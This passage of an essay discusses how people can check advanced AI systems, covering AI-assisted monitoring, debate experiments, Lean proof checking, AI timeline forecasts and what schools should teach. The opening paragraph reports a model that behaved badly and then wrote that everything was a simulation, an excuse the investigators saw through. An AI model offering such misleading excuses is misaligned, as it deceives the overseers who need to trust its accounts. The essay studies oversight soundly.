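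The investigators needed to know enough about computer security to see that the model's excuse was bad. Someone who only read the model's reasoning might have accepted it, as beginners accept a fluent explanation from a chatbot. The investigators then needed to design experiments that could separate what the model wrote from what it did. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that everything is a simulation.

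No school teaches this job as such. It draws on several older ones, and a person might come to it from security work, experimental psychology or statistics. People in each of those fields learn to distrust a plausible story mainly by believing a few that turn out to be false.

### Using AI to check AI

*AI-assisted checking* means using AI systems to help people judge the work or conduct of other AI systems. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, because no team of people could read it all.

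Scrutiny of such systems works best when something other than AI makes the final check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes using AI to translate his own papers into Lean, and gives instructions for any colleague with a subscription to a leading model. The AI writes the code, but Lean checks it and rejects invalid steps. Taylor mainly has to check whether the formal statement says what his paper says, and he is the best person to do that.

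Without a proof checker, people have to decide whether to believe the AI assistant. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate. Each argues for a different answer and attacks the other's case, while a person who knows less than either decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers to questions about a story they weren't allowed to read. Without help, people got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they could read a debate between two models that had seen the story and could quote from it, they got 88 percent right. In an earlier study with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84 percent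 of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

These are large gains, but the judges lacked information rather than ability. Anyone who can read could have settled the question by spending half an hour with the story. Quotations from it were also close to decisive evidence, and the judges could understand them. Someone judging a debate about a flaw in a 200-page proof may not understand the evidence even when they see it.

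Rahman and colleagues came closer to real disputes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by about 10 percent compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 percent for people with mainstream views but only about 5 percent for sceptics, who began with more mistaken beliefs.

That fits the studies of students, in which people who knew more caught more of a calculator's or a chatbot's errors. It suggests that AI help will extend what examiners can do with their knowledge but won't replace that knowledge. Even help that works well could weaken it, as seems to have happened to the people who used a chatbot to spot misinformation. A company that relied on AI-assisted checking would be wise to have its examiners do some of the work unaided, at least to test whether they still can.

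An examiner who uses an AI assistant to scrutinise another AI system also needs a way to check the assistant. If both systems come from the same company and miss the same kind of error, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the examiner will take their agreement as confirmation.

### Forecasts and the time it takes to train someone

A 12-year-old in 2026 who goes to university at 18 and then straight on to a doctorate might finish around 2041. But the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports unanimous agreement among its contributors that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown.

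Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimates that AI capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself is probably responsible for most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from improving itself without people, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

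Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are far too aggressive. He used data from OpenAI and Google to look at the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time in real work inside those companies. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, a model that looks capable of a week's work on a test may manage only an hour or so of the messier work in an office. But at METR's current doubling rate, AI would make up a factor of 33 in only about a year and a half. Naam answers that the real-world figures are growing more slowly than that, and the dispute largely depends on whether they continue to.

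If the AI Futures Project is right, nothing schools do now, including rewriting the sixth-grade curriculum, will produce examiners in time. Even a doctoral student who started this autumn would finish around 2031. The people who scrutinise the first systems of this kind will be those who already have the training. A government that wanted more of them would have to hire mathematicians, statisticians and security researchers away from other work. It would also have to get them computers and access to the companies' evidence, since Buzzard and METR both had the expertise and still needed a company's permission.

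Schools would still have reason to teach these skills, because the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. If governments did slow AI down because too few people could check it, they would gain time to train more, but that time would be of little use if schools had stopped producing students who could be trained.

Even if the forecast is ten years too early, AI would match the best researchers in 2037, four years before our 12-year-old has a doctorate. Today's pupils will examine the first such systems only if progress slows a great deal. In that case their education matters enormously, and the damage from a bad decision would stay hidden for a long time. A school that let chatbots do pupils' algebra in 2026 might not learn of the harm until universities began to complain in the 2030s, and training replacements would take another decade or more.

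A head teacher can't know which forecast to believe, but one of the two possible mistakes would do more harm. If AI overtakes every researcher in 2027, pupils who kept writing their own proofs will have lost some hours each week. If it doesn't, and they stopped, there may be too few people who can tell when a formal statement doesn't match the intended claim. This favours keeping a good deal of unaided work in school, even for someone who thinks the short forecasts are probably right.

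Some pupils should spend those hours learning to supervise AI, since they are expected to do that work later. Two hours of practice with real chatbot answers helped French teenagers ask better questions. But pupils also need to know the subject they are checking. A pupil checking a model's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs to know what a prime is, and will probably check the proof better after trying to prove the result.
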